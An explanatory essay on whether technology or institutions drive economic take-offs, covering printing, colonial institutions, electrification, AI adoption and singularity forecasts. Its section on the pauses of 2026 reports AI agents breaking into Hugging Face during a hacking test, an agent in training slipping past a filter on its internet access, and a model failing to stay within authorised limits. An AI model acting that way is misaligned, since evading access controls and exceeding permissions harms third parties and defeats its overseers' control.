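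Researchers have had more success studying ideas that left evidence in some places but not others. Squicciarini and Voigtländer located the eighteenth-century subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work of the French Enlightenment. Places with subscribers had adopted new technology faster by the 1840s. In Germany, districts with societies that promoted practical improvements later had more skilled mechanics and more useful patents. These results support Mokyr's view that access to knowledge helped industry to spread. They are weaker evidence about how industry began, because both countries industrialized after Britain, and people in promising places may have been more likely to subscribe or to found a society.

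Almelhem and co-authors looked for the change in attitudes directly in 173,000 works printed between 1500 and 1900. The language of progress increased most in practical books on science and politics, and peaked in English works in the 1840s and 1850s. This shows that attitudes changed, as both Mokyr and McCloskey claim, but such a late peak could partly reflect pride in industry that already existed. Respect for commerce is harder to test than access to books, because we can't tell from a sermon or play that praises merchants how many people became merchants as a result.

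Voth thinks everyday customs are a more promising subject than great ideas, because they vary from place to place and bear more directly on population growth. In north-western Europe, economic circumstances came to influence when women married, which could keep births down even when wages rose. He also takes seriously a darker account, that schools, armies and factory rules trained people to obey the clock. Such customs and rules are institutions, so a cultural explanation can also be an institutional one.

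### The prizes of 2024 and 2025

The Nobel memorial prize in economics went to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson in 2024 for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity, and to scholars of innovation in 2025. The two awards need not be read as rival verdicts. The 2024 laureates' best-known evidence concerns former European colonies, and their award did not endorse the claim that English growth began in 1688. In 2005 they had themselves proposed a compromise that gave trade an earlier role.

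In 2025 Mokyr received half the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress. The committee stressed his arguments that people need to know why a technique works to keep improving it, and that society has to be open to change. Aghion and Howitt shared the other half for their model of creative destruction, in which innovators displace one another. The model does not explain how England acquired a market economy with profits to compete for. The committee did not choose between Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution and Allen's.

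## Natural experiments: printing, legal reform and colonial rule

The first industrialisation is a single case, but hundreds of European cities could have acquired a printing press in the fifteenth century, and only some did. Economists can use such differences as a natural experiment, a historical accident that changed one factor in some places but not in similar ones. The unchanged places suggest what would have happened in the others without the change.

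### Presses and city growth

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. By 1500 printers had opened presses in about 11 per cent of Europe's cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) examined whether the cities with presses then grew faster. He measured growth by population because few records of city incomes survive. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who usually came for work.

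Cities with a printing press by 1500 had grown no faster than others during the fifteenth century. Over the next hundred years they grew about 21 per cent more than similar cities without one. But printers looked for customers and wealthy backers, so they may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway.

Assigning presses to cities by lottery would have removed this doubt. Without a lottery, economists look for an instrumental variable, something that affected which cities got a press but could not have affected their growth in any other way. Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Casting good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe secret. The first known published instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. As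 they moved outwards to find work, they tended to reach nearby cities first.

Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the next century by about 2 per cent. If distance affected growth only through printing, four fewer presses per hundred cities explain the whole 2 per cent, so each press must have added about 50 per cent to its own city's population. Dittmar's estimate, which uses unrounded figures and compound growth, is 78 per cent.

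The instrument passes several checks. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth before Gutenberg, or which cities had universities in 1450. Using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead showed no reliable effect. After 1517, as knowledge of the secret technique spread, German cities near Mainz were no longer more likely to gain a press. But cities near Mainz are also near one another, so anything else that favoured that region after 1500 would look like an effect of printing. The 78 per cent estimate also has a margin of error running from about 1 per cent to more than 200 per cent. The evidence that printing helped cities is therefore much stronger than the evidence on the size of the effect.

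Most of the gain from printing went to ports. Dittmar found that a press gave inland cities an advantage too small to distinguish from zero, but that among 45 ports the advantage was very large. He attributes this to bookkeeping manuals and commercial textbooks, such as an arithmetic printed in Treviso in 1478 for young men entering trade. Merchants with cheap water transport could make the most of the skills these books taught. A city also gained from having its own printer because books were expensive to move. Carriage and insurance for 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. On this evidence, the press could trigger growth, but access to trade was nearly a precondition.

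### Printing in China and the Ottoman Empire

Movable type had much less effect in China, where it began, than in Europe. The lecture slides *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024) date Chinese movable characters to around 1000 CE, under the Song dynasty and more than four centuries before Gutenberg. But Chinese printers already carved whole pages into wooden blocks, which they could store and reuse. To switch to movable type, a Chinese printer had to make and sort thousands of different characters, while a European printer needed far fewer. Movable type therefore saved a Chinese printer less than a European one, even with the same demand for books.

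Ignorance of the technology explains little of the Ottoman delay in adopting printing. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, but Ibrahim Müteferrika did not open the first Ottoman Turkish press there until the 1720s. Rulers who feared losing control of religion and law had a reason to hold printing back, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of blocked innovation. Scribes also stood to lose work. But Müteferrika printed only 17 titles in his lifetime even with the sultan's permission, so weak demand probably contributed too. European printers had faced few legal obstacles because their trade was too new for guild rules to cover it.

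China and the Ottoman Empire make it hard to argue that printing has the same effect wherever people know how to do it, although both differed from Europe in too many ways to serve as a natural experiment.

### Settler deaths and colonial rule

Rich countries can afford better courts, so a link between secure property and high income doesn't show which caused the other. In 2001, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used death rates among early Europeans in the colonies to isolate the effect of institutions on income. They argued that Europeans settled where they could expect to survive, and set up protections for property there. Where disease killed them quickly, they more often built "extractive states", which sent wealth to the colonial power and gave little protection to anyone's property. If these institutions lasted, and early death rates affect today's incomes only through them, the death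 rates can serve as an instrument for institutions. The study found that differences in institutions explained much of the difference in income among 64 former colonies.

Few records of settlers' deaths survive from the unhealthiest places, so the three economists used deaths among soldiers, labourers and bishops. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a comment on the study, objected that only 28 of the 64 countries had a death rate from within their own borders. The other 36 had rates from elsewhere, such as the rate from a French campaign in western Mali used for Angola and Uganda. Sixteen Latin American rates came from a total of 19 deaths among three groups of bishops. The economists had multiplied the bishops' rates by 4.25 to make them comparable with those of French soldiers in Mexico.

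Albouy also objected to mixing the death rates of soldiers in barracks with those of soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter and so died of disease more often. The United States and Canada had barracks rates, while poorer countries more often had campaign rates, which biased the comparison in favour of the theory. When he allowed for this and dropped the 36 borrowed rates, the link between death rates and insecure property almost disappeared. With so weak a link, death rates can't be used as an instrument to measure the effect of institutions on income.

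In *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied to a draft of Albouy's comment and agreed that some mortality rates were too high. They had put Mali's at 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers by assuming that replacements would keep dying at the pace of a two-month yellow fever epidemic. They capped every rate at 250, the figure a leading Victorian authority gave for the deadliest places, and reported that the result held even in the 28 countries whose data Albouy accepted. They called his decision to discard the rest arbitrary, since many other sources described how dangerous those places were for Europeans, and said he had classified campaigns inconsistently.

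The cap is a reasonable correction, but a result that depends so much on how a few extreme figures are treated is weak evidence for the size of an effect. According to the statistics blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), many economists still have doubts about the data and the instrument. Better death rates wouldn't solve a problem that matters more for the dispute between technology and institutions. Settlers brought their skills, tools and schooling as well as their laws, and their expected death rate affected all of these, so it can't be used to separate them.

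### French reforms and the two Koreas

Conquest can change laws without bringing in many settlers. French armies occupied parts of Germany after the Revolution of 1789, and in many of them abolished guilds, ended feudal dues and introduced a new civil code. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson compared these areas with the rest of Germany. The French had chosen territory mainly for military reasons rather than for its economic prospects. The reformed areas later urbanised faster, especially after 1850.

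The half-century delay suggests that the reforms did not start industrialisation by themselves. They may have made it easier to use machines and railways once these arrived, largely from Britain. The French also reformed parts of the Rhineland and Westphalia, which had rich coalfields, so anyone who credits the reforms has to separate their effect from the effect of coal that Fernihough and O'Rourke found.

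The contrast is starker in Korea. In 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union divided a country with one language and a long common history. The North began with most of the heavy industry, but by South Korean estimates the South now has more than twenty times the North's income per person. Geography and older culture can hardly explain a gap that opened so recently. This one case shows how much damage a whole set of institutions can do, but the two states came to differ in property rights, planning, foreign trade, military spending and allies all at once, so the comparison doesn't identify which of these caused it. Nor is it a test of democracy, because South Korea was also a dictatorship for much of its fastest growth.

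### German cities that changed their laws

Dittmar and Meisenzahl (2020), in *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth*, studied a narrower change in more places. After Martin Luther began the Protestant Reformation in 1517, some German cities passed laws, called church ordinances, that gave secular officials control of schools, hospitals and poor relief. The laws made schooling compulsory, and free for the poor. Inspectors checked that teachers turned up, and auditors checked the "common chest" that held the money for services. Luther had asked for schools to produce "men to govern", and most school plans did not mention Bible reading.

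The study covers 239 cities, of which 103 passed such a law and kept it. Many of the others became Protestant too, so Dittmar and Meisenzahl could separate the effect of the law from that of the religion. In Bautzen, for instance, Protestants agreed to share the cathedral with the Catholic bishop, and the city's institutions did not change. The researchers also compared cities under the same ruler. Protestantism by itself predicted no extra growth, but cities with such a law were 24 to 37 per cent larger in 1800 than similar cities without one.

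A biographical dictionary of notable Germans helps explain how this happened. Cities with laws averaged 23.5 notable people after 1520, against 5.5 elsewhere, but they already had more before then (1.4 against 0.3), so the averages alone don't prove much. The timing is better evidence, because the two groups attracted notable migrants at similar rates until the 1520s, when arrivals in the cities with laws jumped. The number of notable people born there rose more slowly. Administrators, teachers and clergy came first, and the gains in business built up only over later generations. The reformers had set out to staff a government, and the benefit to commerce seems to have been unintended.

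Cities that passed the laws might still have had better prospects for some other reason, so Dittmar and Meisenzahl used plague outbreaks between 1500 and 1522 as an instrument. An outbreak could kill a quarter of a town. Leading citizens often fled, which discredited them, and the newcomers who replaced the dead later gained political rights. In 1533 the preacher Andreas Osiander scolded Nuremberg's council for abandoning the city in earlier epidemics. Once Luther's followers had a programme that included care for the sick, citizens who had lived through plague had a grievance against their leaders and an alternative to support. Each outbreak raised a city's chance of passing a law by about 14 percentage points.

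Trading cities tended to have plague more often, so the researchers controlled for each city's earlier outbreaks. The remaining differences in outbreaks were largely due to chance, since plague could hit one town and miss its neighbour. Outbreaks at other times in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries had no reliable connection with a city's size in 1800, which suggests that plague itself did not help cities grow.

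With this instrument, the estimated effect is far larger, and a city with a law ends up about five times as large as one without. That is hard to believe, and the margin of error runs from almost no difference to about 25 times as large. The plague results support the view that the laws caused growth, but the simpler comparison gives a more plausible estimate of the effect. The laws also introduced several reforms together and usually followed a popular revolt against the city's leaders, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from schools, honest accounts or the change in who held power.

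Both sides of the wider dispute can cite this study. The laws were institutions, but they worked largely by training and attracting people with knowledge. Technology also helped produce the laws, since historians doubt the Reformation could have spread without printing. Among cities with presses, religious publishing rose first in those that later passed laws. But the laws did not raise growth more in cities with printing than in cities without it. Most likely, the press was a precondition for the Reformation, and local politics then determined which cities gained from it.

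### Catching up and moving the frontier

All these studies compare places in the same period, so they can explain why one city or country did better than another. But a forecast of a singularity depends on the frontier, the best techniques in use anywhere, which advances only when somebody finds a better method than anyone had before. A country can catch up without moving the frontier, by adopting methods that others already have.

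A comparison between places leaves out any benefit they share. Suppose a press makes its own city grow by an extra 20 per cent, and the ideas it prints make every city grow by 10 per cent. A researcher who compares cities with and without presses will find the 20 per cent and miss the 10. The comparison can also overstate the benefit. If a press draws 1,000 people from one city to another, the gap between them widens by 2,000 although the total has not changed.

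Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18 to 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, assuming that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of other cities. He presents evidence for this assumption. In the German study, migrants to the cities with laws came overwhelmingly from smaller towns, so part of the cities' gain may have been the small towns' loss.

Economists have found no sign, however, that printing raised productivity across whole economies. Bouscasse and colleagues found no growth in English productivity before 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg. Printing may have affected too small a part of the economy to show up in these figures, or its main effect may have come later, through science. Dittmar thinks skilled workers who moved from place to place did more than books to spread industrial techniques.

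The German laws helped places that were behind the most. Among the 48 cities with more than about 5,000 people in 1500, those that passed laws were on average slightly smaller in 1800 than those that did not. Only 12 of these cities lacked a law, so the difference could be chance. The cost of bringing in food also limited the size of all large cities. Still, the study provides no evidence that better schools and cleaner government pushed the leading cities further ahead.

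South Korea's growth has the same limitation as evidence. A country that produces a fifth as much per worker as the leader has to grow about 4 percentage points a year faster to close the gap in forty years, or at about 6 per cent if the leader grows at 2 per cent. Once it has caught up, it has nobody left to copy, so its growth falls to 2 per cent unless it can speed up invention. A forecaster can conclude that good institutions allow a poor country to grow at 6 per cent, but not that they would allow the whole world to do so.

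Researchers could measure the technological frontier more directly by counting techniques that were new to the world, rather than people in cities. But good ideas spread, so places without a press or a new law eventually benefit too, and no comparison group remains. A clean experiment would need several worlds that did not share ideas. The closest historical equivalent is Kremer's comparison of regions that rising seas cut off from one another, which has only four cases.

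## How quickly economies take up new technology, including AI

An invention can advance the technological frontier as soon as it works, but it adds little to output until many people use it. The electric motor is the standard example of how long that can take. The economic historian Paul David (1989) used it to explain why computers seemed to do so little for productivity, writing that people in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

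### Factories built around a shaft

A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine. The engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another order.

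Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. For years afterwards, most of those that switched replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machines around 1900, and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

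The large gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that factories could then place machines in the order of the work. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey because their walls no longer held up heavy shafting, and one section could stop without halting the rest. In figures that Devine reprints, output per hour of labour in American manufacturing rose 28 per cent in the twenty years to 1919 and 72 per cent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell 30 per cent in the first period and rose 52 per cent in the second.

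Old factories that still worked were one reason for the delay. Suppose a steam factory costs 100 a year to run, and an electric one costs 70 a year to run plus 40 a year to pay for the building. Someone who already owns the steam factory keeps it, because 100 is less than 110. Someone who needs a new factory has to pay for a building either way, so they choose electric, which costs less to run. If cheaper power cuts the electric factory's running cost to 55, its total cost falls to 95, and even the owner of the old factory saves money by replacing it.

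Electric power became cheaper after about 1914, partly because of better generators and partly because of politics. Electricity companies largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to build and finance regional networks. Meanwhile, labour became more expensive. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers became more selective and tried to keep their workers longer, while new high schools supplied people who could learn a series of routines.

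David and Wright therefore reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s. The productivity surge required the electric motor, and its pace depended on how quickly factories were rebuilt. The trigger is harder to identify because cheap power, expensive labour and a building boom came at the same time.

Britain had the same motors as America but a more fragmented electricity supply until Parliament created a central board in 1926. By the end of the 1930s, British factories had caught up and were about as electrified as American ones. Yet the combined productivity of labour and capital in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with more than 5 per cent in America in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that weaker schooling and training were part of the reason. They also warn against using the motor's adoption curve to predict the computer's,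 because the pace of adoption depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has made yet.

### Have adoption lags shortened?

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Both studies found shorter lags for newer technologies. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries have converged three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of older ones.

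This is good evidence that technologies now reach most countries sooner, but the 45-year average is a poor guide to a singularity. It includes the countries that waited longest, while a speed-up at the frontier needs only the leading economies to adopt. The average could fall because poor countries catch up, even if the leaders take as long as ever. Researchers are also more likely to study a recent invention if it has already spread, which could make new technologies seem to spread faster than they do.

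A country may get its first telephones early and still have very few decades later. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that rich and poor countries had become more alike in how soon they adopted a technology, but less alike in how widely they then used it.

Institutions probably account for some of the shorter lags. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that how quickly a country adopted a technology depended mainly on its education, type of government and openness to trade, and on whether it had adopted the technology's predecessors. They attributed faster adoption since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in these respects.

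Major technologies have also started to raise productivity sooner. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830 because the industries that first used it were small. Computers had a larger and faster effect. Kishtainy thinks AI's effect could come sooner still, though it has been modest so far.

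### AI in firms

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms about their use of AI every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the older and newer figures don't form one series.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, as measured by the new question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share had reached about 22 per cent. If it kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms would use AI by 2031, but adoption seldom rises at a constant rate.

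Firms have become fairly good at predicting how many of them will use AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 per cent. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 per cent were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the period to early May, reports that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to use it within the following six months, so firms were planning a gradual rise.

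The share of firms using AI understates how many people it reaches, because small and large firms count equally. Firms that used AI at the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 per cent of people said they used generative AI for work. This figure may be higher because employees can use a chatbot before their company adopts AI.

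More large companies are expanding their use of AI, but most companies do not yet report any effect on profit. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

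Programming should be one of the easiest places to find a large effect from AI. According to He and co-authors, code output doubled at one firm. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. They found no matching rise in downloads.

The first two of those numbers can be consistent. Suppose writing code takes a third of the work behind a release, and designing, checking and testing take the rest. If AI makes people 2.8 times as fast at writing code and changes nothing else, the same effort produces about 27 per cent more releases. The company is like a mill that has bought a motor but kept its shafts. The missing downloads are a separate problem, since faster programming doesn't give customers more time to try new software.

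### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will follow this older pattern. They divide its progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this process with factory electrification and expects the effects to unfold over decades.

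"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people are cautious about adopting AI when mistakes could do serious harm. A review of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, found that most relied on simple techniques that were decades old. A hospital program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

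Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the later stages hold back the earlier ones. Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for a system to fail in real conditions before they can learn from its failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Self-driving cars took more than two decades for this reason, while a chess program can play itself millions of times without hurting anyone. On their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because benefits and harms come from using AI rather than from developing it.

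The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis program, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is good evidence that individuals can bypass slow institutions, but weaker evidence of a large effect, since a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may still run the clinic as before. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

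AI Futures Project has a better argument about the AI companies themselves, which face little regulation, are skilled users of their own products, and can put a new model to work at once. If using each model to build the next sets off an intelligence explosion, AI could improve enormously before the rest of the economy has reorganised. The group writes that worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" inside these companies. The resulting systems could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, though the group accepts that factories and robots would be harder to change.

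Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies the central disagreement as whether AI can advance in an isolated laboratory or needs continual feedback from the outside world. If a laboratory is enough, AI research passes the workshop test for a technology, because one organisation can benefit from it without anyone else's cooperation.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most direct figures on AI's current share of AI research. It reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need an outside check. It also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research.

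The two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go only 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. A rapid rise in automation can therefore have a limited effect on progress, and the lack of a doubling doesn't show that the index is wrong.

Cunningham and his co-authors, several of them academic economists, calculated how strong the effect would have to be. They ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, even if companies added no more researchers or computers. Their condition is

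return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI > 1.

The return to research is the ratio of growth in the efficiency of algorithms to growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1. For the other two terms, they measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points have to roughly triple research effort as well, so each point has to raise effort by about 15 per cent.

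The best estimate so far is about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, over a period when the company's models gained about 16 points. A 9 per cent rise for each of those points compounds to a factor of four. At that rate, a gain of seven points would raise research effort by about 85 per cent instead of tripling it, so progress would slow down unless companies kept adding people and chips.

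In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A doubling over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point, and the true figure could well be lower, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them.

But an average can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of those 16 points, the latest models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The return to research is uncertain too, since companies don't publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, but it hasn't said what that share was.

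Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can at most double. A shortage of chips for experiments could limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. In that case, research on algorithms could accelerate while economic output did not, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

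An acceleration also might not be obvious when it began. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simpler model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. A forecaster who watches only test scores could therefore miss such feedback or infer it where there is none. Measuring how much each new model adds to research would be more informative, but most of the necessary data is available only to the companies.

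### The pauses of 2026

AI Futures Project wrote that no particular obstacle stops the laboratories from quickly using their latest models, but some obstacles appeared in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Also in August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

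OpenAI went further in late September. After an agent in training slipped past a filter on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

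These decisions by organisations slowed a technology that already worked, which shows that the laboratories face institutional limits. The summer pauses were short, however. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run. The September pause could matter more because it has no fixed end and covers tool use, which research agents need. If it lasts, it will weaken the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure. It is too recent for anyone to estimate its effect.

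One company's pause also does little to stop its competitors. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's decision. OpenAI's position resembles that of Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler, who would like to forbid railways but has a neighbour that is building them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that when organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single company is. A pause by one company might therefore delay its own products much more than it delays progress at the frontier.

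Opposition from outside the industry may be harder for companies to reverse. According to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion were cancelled over three years. The count doesn't show how many of these projects the companies replaced elsewhere. If better algorithms still need more computing power to be useful, decisions about land and electricity could limit AI research as well as the use of AI.

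## What each view implies for forecasts of a singularity

During 2026, AI models kept improving, while their makers paused some work and local opposition stopped some data centres. Forecasters who think technology determines the pace of change would give most weight to the improvement in models and expect growth to follow soon. Those who think institutions determine it would give more weight to the pauses, the local opposition and the slow spread of AI through firms. Some think technology and institutions have to change together, and others think a new way of organising people could start the next transition without any new machine.

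### Forecasts of AGI and forecasts of growth

Most published dates are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks, rather than for a jump in economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of this work, defines AGI by performance on tasks and leaves economic transformation out of the definition. It reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for what it calls high-level machine intelligence. That median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's, which suggests that the experts' dates aren't very firm.

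Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a higher standard, transformative AI, which means machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The arrival dates they collect run from 2027, in work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, to 2047, although not every source used their definition. Growth might not speed up until later, because people would still have to build the machines in large numbers and put them to use. Growiec and Prettner expect growth to rise after that towards 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly the historical growth rate of computing power, because output could then expand as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They assume that electricity and other hardware don't run short.

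An intelligence explosion might also come before any rise in growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mainly expects ordinary growth of 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, forecasters will get no warning from growth statistics.

### If technology sets the pace

On the view that technology drove the turning points, growth speeds up soon after machines can do most work, because competition pushes firms and governments to use them. The AI Futures Project argues along these lines that AI companies can adopt their own models at once. The most useful signs are how many kinds of task machines can do without help and how much each new model speeds up the research behind the next one. Economic output is a less useful sign because it would be among the last things to change.

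Tom Davidson used growth theory to assess this kind of forecast in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth by 2100 at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would then do so at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a minimum of about 10 per cent for the chance of explosive growth by 2100, though elsewhere in the report he estimates about 30 per cent.

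No large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 per cent a year, but Davidson thinks that dismissing a growth rate because it is unprecedented would have misled people in the past. On Roodman's figures, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in about 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30 per cent altogether, but the early figures are too weak to show when another tenfold rise would come.

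Davidson says less about institutions. He lists regulation, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust among the bottlenecks that might keep growth below 30 per cent. He thinks it less likely than not that any of them would, because the rewards for removing them would be enormous and only one country would need to succeed. The historical dispute is most relevant to this question, but he admits that he spent very little time on it.

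Davidson looked for early signs in seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus had proposed for whether information technology was leading to explosive growth. One test was whether capital's share of income was rising. In American data up to about 2014, five of the tests showed no sign of explosive growth, and the other two pointed to it only around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, though he expects figures for machine learning alone to show signs of it earlier.

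The warning could still be short. Suppose an industry makes up 1 per cent of output and grows by 42 per cent a year, the rate one forecast gave for deep learning between 2017 and 2023, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. At first the industry adds about 0.4 percentage points to overall growth, which is easy to miss. Within about eight years it makes up a tenth of the economy and adds about 4 points. Very few industries grow that fast for that long, so fast growth in an industry is a weak sign of a wider acceleration while the industry is still small.

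The historian Ian Morris reaches a similar forecast from a much longer record. In the interview *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, he argues that slow growth in industrial economies hides new technologies whose effect is "about to hit us in a big way". He compares machine intelligence to a species that replaces a less intelligent one, and doubts that people could stop it any more than Neanderthals could have stopped *Homo sapiens*. This comparison leaves almost no role for institutions. The pauses of 2026 give a reason to doubt the comparison, because companies did stop parts of their work, at least for a while.

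Morris's own history also includes long reversals, such as the collapse around 1200 BCE, from which the eastern Mediterranean took centuries to recover. He thinks each decline tends to stop at a higher level than the last, but a rising trend that can be interrupted for centuries is little help in forecasting a particular decade.

A forecaster can also think that technology sets the pace and still expect slow progress. One example is the philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* questions whether machines could become many times more intelligent than any person within months or years. His objections, as Riley Harris summarises them, are mostly technical. Engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer hardware between 1971 and 2014, but by one estimate the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in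 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware produced only linear gains.

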